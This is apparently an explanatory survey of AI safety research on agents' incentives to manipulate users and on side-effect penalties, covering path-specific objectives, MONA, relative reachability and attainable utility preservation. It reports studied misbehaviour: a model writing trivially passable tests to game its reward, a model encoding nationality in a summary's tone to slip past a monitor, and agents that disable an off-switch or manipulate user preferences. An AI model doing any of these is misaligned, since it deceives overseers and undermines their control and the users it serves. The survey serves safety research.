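Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the app for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward. The predictions must not include the effects of earlier articles, so the designer could train the model on articles offered one at a time.

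### Letting opinions take their natural course

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this remedy into a general method. They call a part of the state delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are one example, since it may be unethical to rank them. Another is the code that calculates the reward, because an agent that altered the code could also remove the penalty for doing so.

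The method has four steps:

1. Divide the state into a delicate part z, such as the user's opinions, and the rest, s.
2. Choose a default action and predict how the delicate part would develop after it. Call this prediction z̄.
3. For each action the agent might take, simulate the rest of the process with z̄ in place of the real z.
4. Train the agent to maximise the return in this simulation, E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, z̄ₜ, aₜ) ].

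With a balanced article as the default, starting with a polarising one now scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and starting with a balanced one scores 1.2, so the agent no longer gains from hardening the user's views.

The prediction z̄ can come from simulating a trusted policy, from a rule for how opinions usually change, or from assuming that opinions don't change. The reward for predicted clicks takes the last approach. In all three cases, z̄ must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence opinions.

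Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. If the person's position is delicate, the agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one.

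The agent can still adapt to changes it had no reason to cause, so it takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so sometimes pushed the person by accident. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for each push. With the same penalty, the ordinary agent's total was −1.

This objective also removes incentives to do good. If the designer added a reward for the person being back on dry land, the agent would still gain nothing from a rescue, because the simulation would leave out the change in the person's position.

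### What if the influence is accidental?

An agent with no incentive to change opinions may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the delicate state must be unlikely to harm it. They compare this to computer security, where making users type a folder's name before they delete it prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder. Their method suits systems with this kind of protection because it removes the agent's incentive to change the delicate state deliberately.

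Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked came back more often, and users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful, which favoured recommenders that made users more predictable. They treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because earning loyalty through good service seemed acceptable.

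When the path-specific objective determined which recommenders to copy, users' preferences changed more slowly. Accuracy was about the same, and loyalty changed as much as before. All three ways of predicting z̄ gave similar results and added less than 15% to the training time.

The preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate recommendations changed them more because they kept showing people the same topics. The simulation was designed to be unstable, so removing the incentive could not make the recommenders safe.

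Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a single example can show that a system is unstable, but that stability is hard to prove. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for isolated systems, such as the code that calculates the reward, and for political preferences, which already withstand competing pressures. But they also describe a user who is most interested in articles that happen to be radicalising. A recommender could radicalise this user just by matching their current interests.

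### Who chooses the graph and the natural course?

Designers have to decide which variables to include in the graph, which arrows to draw and which parts of the state are delicate. Everitt and colleagues argue that the arrows often follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. For example, the app's designers know that its reward comes from clicks. They may not know whether articles change opinions, but they can include that arrow anyway, accepting a possible false alarm so that they don't miss an incentive.

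Choosing the delicate variables is harder. Farquhar and colleagues call it a complicated ethical decision, but argue that putting political beliefs off limits is easier than specifying which beliefs are good. They also concede that beliefs are difficult to observe. Beyond a single step, experiments alone are generally not enough to calculate path-specific effects like these, so the calculation needs a simulator or untestable assumptions.

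*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) objects that the natural course is not always a good standard. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but will become one only if his AI assistant encourages him, and he will hate it if he does. Without the assistant he would keep his dream, so if the assistant is judged by his natural preferences, it should make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he is.

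Carroll and colleagues say the assistant has an incentive to influence Derek's preferences, because every optimal policy changes them. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition it has no such incentive, because the change is only a side effect of making him a poet. The two groups disagree about what "incentive" means, but under either definition Derek ends up miserable and stability is the condition that fails.

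The natural course also rules out beneficial influence as a goal, although people may use a tutor or a therapy chatbot because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues show that the mathematics cannot distinguish good influence from bad. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would want more of them once he had seen some. The same numbers could describe someone who dislikes exercise until they take it up.

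Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives an agent could pursue when people's preferences can change. Each objective either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. For example, if the agent has to keep preferences exactly on their natural course, the only acceptable policy in most of the paper's examples is to do nothing.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid having to choose delicate variables by removing the incentive to control any later state. Their method trains the agent to maximise only

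r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where the approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. Future rewards are not part of the objective, so no path leads from the current action through later states to the reward. The news app would earn today's click plus an editor's judgement of whether the article serves the reader well. Farquhar and colleagues describe the reward for predicted clicks as a special case with approval alone.

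They tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, which had to write tests for a program and then the program itself. The model earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. MONA used the same rewards but did not let the reward for the program influence how the model wrote the tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had withheld.

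In another experiment, the model had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never penalised it. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the model's decisions.

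The hidden signal returned when approval depended on the result of having a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The frozen copy reacted to the tone of the summary, so the agent could earn approval by influencing the copy. The overseer must therefore judge whether an action looks sensible without seeing its outcome.

MONA does not stop an agent from cheating in a single step or misleading the overseer. It also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer would not understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. The approval term matters too. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait because the loss of trust comes later.

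### Penalising side effects

Path-specific objectives allow the agent to change the delicate state if it gains nothing from doing so, whereas side-effect penalties discourage the change whatever the reason. In BreakableBottles, the designers specified the side effect to avoid. More general penalties are meant to work without designers having to list the side effects.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a multiple of d from the reward, where

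d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(0, R(s′, x) − R(s, x)), summed over all states x.

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and |S| is the number of states. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, shrinks as x takes more steps to reach, and is 0 if the agent can't reach x. Like the modal tasks discussed earlier, this penalty depends on what the agent could do.

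Suppose a room has two vases, each either broken or intact, which gives four combinations. If we ignore the agent's position and the number of steps, breaking one vase makes two of the four combinations unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler penalty based on whether the agent can restore the baseline would be 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

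The choice of baseline can create new problems:

| Baseline | Comparison | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the run began | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase, collects the reward, then puts it back to be broken |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores delayed effects unless it simulates what happens next |

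The inaction baseline fails because the vase would have broken without the agent. The agent therefore keeps receiving a penalty after rescuing the vase, since an intact vase differs from the baseline. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent only once, when it moves the vase.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines on small grids, scoring the desired behaviour 1 and the unsafe behaviour 0. Some penalties made the agent score worse than it did with no penalty. In the sushi task, relative reachability with the starting-state baseline lowered the score from 0.8 to 0. In the vase task, a penalty with the inaction baseline and discounting lowered it from 0.98 to 0. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in both tasks and in a third, where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

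### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. In the version that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose, the agent maximises

r(s, a) − λ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Each Qᵢ is the best return the agent could achieve on an auxiliary reward after the action, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Suppose doing nothing leaves two auxiliary values at 5 each, and pushing a crate changes them to 3 and 6. The absolute changes add up to 3, and the values after doing nothing add up to 10, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 3/10, or about 0.2. The auxiliary rewards can be random, because breaking something usually affects many goals, including the one the designer forgot to specify.

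The formula counts increases in auxiliary value as well as decreases, because a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If someone is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch increases every auxiliary value.

Turner and colleagues compared several penalties in five small grids. With their own penalty, an agent that used a perfect model to simulate nine steps ahead passed every test. With relative reachability, using an inaction baseline and penalizing only decreases, the agent failed two tests: it disabled the off-switch in one and put the rescued vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass with their baseline and absolute differences, so the results do not show that measuring changes in the ability to achieve goals works better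 than measuring changes in the ability to reach states. Their own agent also disabled the switch when it had no model to simulate delayed effects.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) scaled the method up to SafeLife, a game in which an agent creates or removes patterns of living cells. The reward ignores disturbances to green cells, which count as side effects. The penalty used a single auxiliary reward that the agent had learned from random exploration. The table compares the result with PPO without a penalty.

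| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | Higher than PPO | 28% of PPO's |
| Create patterns among more green cells | Lower than PPO | 63% |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

These figures vary between experiments. In another set of runs on the first task, the same settings gave 98% of PPO's reward and just over half of its side effects. The agents were also tested in the same environments they had trained in. With a much larger λ, the agents stopped moving.

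### What counts as doing nothing?

An inaction baseline can leave harm unpenalized when doing nothing would also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but acknowledge that this is hard to define without reference to the task. Counterfactual harm also depends on the choice of default.

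*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a different criticism, that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, so an injury to a person who has no effect on the agent's auxiliary goals would bring no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising increases in attainable utility can also discourage desirable changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes. This avoids that problem but gives up the protection against disabling an off-switch.

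### From small grids to language models

Overman and Bayati (2026) apply these ideas to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They note that attainable utility preservation requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to set λ and gives no guarantee on how often harm occurs. Their method replaces the auxiliary values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, and penalises actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. Like a Lagrange multiplier, λ rises after a violation and falls after a safe action.

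This keeps the long-run rate of violations at or below a chosen target if the default is safe enough and the system can observe violations. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rates were close to the targets. The penalty uses absolute differences, so it also discourages actions that every overseer considers much better than the default.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

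Researchers have also begun to test whether language models avoid side effects without a special penalty. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a model controls a vehicle and can avoid running over animals by using extra fuel, but the task's objectives never mention this harm. Every model tested ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, so how much extra fuel the models would use to avoid harm depended on the type of animal.
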